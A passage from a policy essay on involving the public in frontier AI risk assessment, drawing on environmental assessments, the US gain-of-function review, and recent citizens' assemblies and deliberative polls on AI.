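A separate body of research is less open to that suspicion because participation was not its intended subject. Ronald Mitchell and colleagues studied assessments of global problems such as climate change and ozone depletion, and concluded that participation explained much of the variation in how far the assessments influenced policy. Involving the people who would use an assessment could make it more relevant to them and more credible, partly because they supplied local knowledge.

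The review also addressed the fear that a more legitimate process produces worse decisions. In Beierle and Cayford's cases, the correlations between five kinds of success, including better decisions and greater trust, were all positive, with a median of 0.46. At that median, success on one measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in another (0.46² ≈ 0.21). This is good evidence that legitimacy doesn't have to come at the expense of quality, but it doesn't show that legitimacy causes quality.

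For frontier AI, the most important gap is in the evidence on accuracy, because these studies did not compare risk estimates made with and without the public against what later happened. They also mostly involved environmental agencies with legal duties and parties who were fairly easy to identify. It is reasonable to expect that well-run participation would improve the choice of questions for an AI assessment and make the assessment more useful to readers, but it is unknown whether it would make the estimated probability of a catastrophe more accurate.

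### The gain-of-function process

The US government tried to combine analysis and deliberation for a hazard much closer to those of frontier AI. In October 2014 it paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. It also began a public process that was meant to produce a new funding policy and end the pause, according to Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016).

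The government divided the work among several bodies, according to a 2016 draft report by the NSABB, the federal government's advisory board on biosecurity. The board first advised on how to design a study of the risks and benefits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then hired Gryphon, a consulting firm, to do the study, and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. The National Academies held two public symposia. The board's last task was to recommend how the government should evaluate proposed experiments.

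Analysis and discussion alternated throughout. Gryphon presented its results at an open meeting in January 2016, where the NSABB took comments in person and by email and discussed a draft of its own report. By the time it met to finish that report in May, the board had held six public meetings and consulted people in the US and abroad. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began sending a narrow class of proposals through an extra review before funding.

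The process avoided several mistakes that are common in AI assessments. Outsiders could comment on the study's design before anyone knew the results, and the ethical questions were analyzed separately from the technical ones. The pause also gave people who wanted the research to continue a reason to finish the discussion, whereas an AI company that is already selling its product benefits from a longer discussion.

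The process also had weaknesses. Data on laboratory accidents were so poor that Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments but not estimate their absolute size. The NIH, which funds much of this research, commissioned the risk analysis. The meetings were open to anyone, but people had to know about them and care enough to attend, so the attendees represented interested parties better than affected ones. Nobody knows whether the policy prevented an accident.

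The whole process took three years and two months. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level.

### Public deliberation on AI

Developers have experimented with public input since 2023. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a version of its Claude model on the resulting principles. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Both experiments dealt with how a model should behave rather than how dangerous it was.

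Later exercises have been larger or more carefully designed. In October 2025 a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law brought together 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The researchers also surveyed control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. If a control group's opinions change as much as the participants', the cause is probably the news and not the discussion. The law covers algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, so the poll had little to do with frontier models.

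A month later, 503 people in India and the US discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with six companies, including Microsoft and Oracle. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question was about whether a company should hold an agent back. The forum's stated benefit was to help companies develop products that respond to public opinion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another round with more companies for 2026.

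The Swiss assembly let its members choose the issues. Its organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organizers drew 40 of them by lot, with adjustments for age, sex, education and politics. Volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, and the adjustments overcorrected for this but only partly corrected a shortage of people on the political right. After two weekends in November 2025, the members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and limits on how far AI systems may make decisions on their own.

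Other assemblies have dealt with narrower or more local matters. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) describes one in North Rhine-Westphalia that met from April to June 2026 and gave the state parliament's president recommendations on digital services for older people. In Edinburgh that spring, 99 people spent a day on proposals for the Scottish and UK governments, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The Belgian Federal Government held a citizen panel on AI over three weekends in 2024.

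Online exercises reach far more people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds of dialogue in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. In a later round, 1,103 people in 69 countries could vote on one another's ideas as well as answer questions. The Project cautions that this is not a nationally representative poll, and an average of 16 people per country is too few for one.

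Judging by their organizers' descriptions, none of these exercises was set up to inform the risk characterization of a particular model before its release, though a developer may have tried this privately. The exercises' effects on policy are also hard to trace, because most produced recommendations that nobody had promised to follow.

Surveys of public concern could be useful to assessors. In the Swiss survey, 81 percent of respondents were very or extremely worried about malicious uses such as hacking, 77 percent about telling real information from fake, and 63 percent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Developers' frameworks cover malicious uses and parts of the worry about powerful or uncontrollable AI, but tend to give less attention to fake content. The survey gives developers a reason to explain why fake content gets less attention, though it doesn't prove that they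 should change this, especially since only about one in ten people replied and the questionnaire supplied the list of worries.

### Competence, polarization, capture and cover

Participants in deliberative polls learn facts, and those who learn the most change their opinions the most. This partly answers the most common objection to involving the public, that ordinary people don't understand the subject. The National Academies also recommended paying for technical help from sources that the participants trust. But two weekends won't prepare anyone to find a flaw in a safety case, and although many of the Swiss proposals are sensible, none points out a flaw of that kind. It would be better to ask such a panel how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, since experts have no special authority on that question.

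Another worry is that groups become more extreme as people with similar views encourage one another. The 2008 review found that people were as likely to become less polarized as more polarized after deliberative polls. Participants also became more consistent in how they ranked the options. A separate experiment on paying to plant trees found no sign that members of a group converged on one view. Skilled moderators and balanced briefings may partly explain these results, so an unmoderated meeting might go worse. A convener also shouldn't insist on agreement. Beierle (2000) cites a critic who wanted such processes to aim less at consensus and more at competent problem-solving, even if not everyone accepted the result.

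Organized groups can capture a process because they have the staff to attend every meeting. Choosing participants by lot makes this harder, since a lobbyist can't arrange to be selected. But whoever writes the questions and the briefing still has a lot of influence, and a developer that funds a panel on its own model has the same conflict of interest as one that hires its own auditor. An independent convener could choose the questions, and critics of the developer could check the briefing before the participants read it.

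An organization can also use participation as cover for a decision it has already made, accepting input without really considering it. The Academies called this "illusory deliberation". Arvai's experiment suggests that it could work, at least until people notice. It is easier to notice if the developer says at the start what it will and won't change, and afterwards publishes each recommendation with its response. If all the recommendations match the original plan, the panel probably achieved little.

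### Secrecy

Developers can't publish everything a panel might want to know. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself do harm, and developers also have commercial secrets to protect. These limits are a serious objection to letting a public panel review test results, but a weak one to letting it discuss which risks are tolerable. The gain-of-function board webcast its meetings even though it dealt with some of the most sensitive research in biology.

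A few representatives whom the panel trusts could see the confidential material and answer the panel's questions. If the panel asks whether the tests covered attacks on hospitals, for example, a representative can say yes or no without describing the attacks. The panel has to trust the answer, so it matters who chose the representative. The National Academies' *Implementing the New Approach* adds a useful check by asking whether anyone can review the claim that something must stay confidential.

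### Agreeing on the procedure before the next model

Speed is a harder problem, because a four-day panel might need months of preparation and a developer may have only weeks between the last test and the planned release. One reply is that skipping participation doesn't save time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need* argues from climate policy that a government that doesn't listen builds the wrong things in the wrong places. This argument, like the 1996 committee's claim about avoided delays, is less persuasive for AI companies, which have so far been able to release models without winning over their critics.

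*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical remedy in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of the people they represent. This would save time, but people who send an agent don't learn from the discussion or change their minds because of it, which is much of the purpose of deliberation. It would also be odd to rely on AI agents to judge whether an AI model is safe. The public is divided on letting AI make decisions for people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's global dialogue, 36.6 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, while the Swiss assembly opposed the idea of AI deciding in people's place.

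The 1996 committee suggested a simpler approach for decisions that an agency makes by the thousand, such as permits for small discharges into a river. A broad group would deliberate about a general procedure, which the agency would then apply without a new debate each time. People could appeal individual decisions, and a similarly broad group would review the procedure from time to time.

A frontier release is not that routine. It better fits a category that the National Academies called repeated, wide-impact decisions, such as permits for power plants. These resemble one another enough for part of the work to become standard, but each may need something extra. Applied to AI, the division might look like this:

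| Matter | What people settle in advance | What the developer does for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to assess | The list, and how to add to it | Tests for each harm and reports any new one |
| Baseline | Which older tools to compare with | Reports results against that baseline |
| Cost of errors | How much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm | Applies the ratio to its estimate |
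| Notice | Whom to tell, and how long before release | Sends them its findings |
| Exceptions | Which events require a fresh discussion | Checks for them, subject to appeal |

This could work quickly for judgments about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a panel can't agree on one ratio but concludes that missing a dangerous model is between 10 and 50 times as bad as putting safeguards on a harmless one. By the formula given earlier, the developer should then add safeguards once the probability of danger passes a threshold somewhere between 2 and 9 percent. If assessors put the probability for a new model at 15 percent, it needs safeguards wherever in that range the threshold lies, and if they put it at 1 percent, it doesn't. More discussion would be needed only if their estimate fell between 2 and 9 percent.

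If there were 30 releases a year, a four-day panel for each would take 120 days of meetings. An eight-day deliberation on the procedure, plus four-day panels for two models that don't fit it, would take 16 days.

The list of exceptions has to cover any model with abilities the procedure wasn't designed for, and people outside the company need enough time to argue that it has left one out. The two days' notice OpenAI gave for Astra would have made any right of appeal nearly useless. Even two or three weeks' notice would be a considerable change.

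Developers and governments could set such a procedure as part of their work on risk thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, both the companies that promised thresholds and the governments that planned to define them said that input from a range of trusted actors was important. The workshops that Raman and colleagues held on thresholds were a good start, but most people at risk from a model don't belong to an organization that gets invited to such events. A panel drawn by lot could discuss the same questions and put its own to the specialists.

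Someone also has to make sure that the results affect decisions. The Academies suggested declaring in advance that the results would bind the agency, or keeping the forum running to monitor how the agency carries them out, as some towns have done with landfills. A developer that writes its own procedure can change it later, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, so the promise to answer a panel would be firmer in a law or in a code that several developers had signed.
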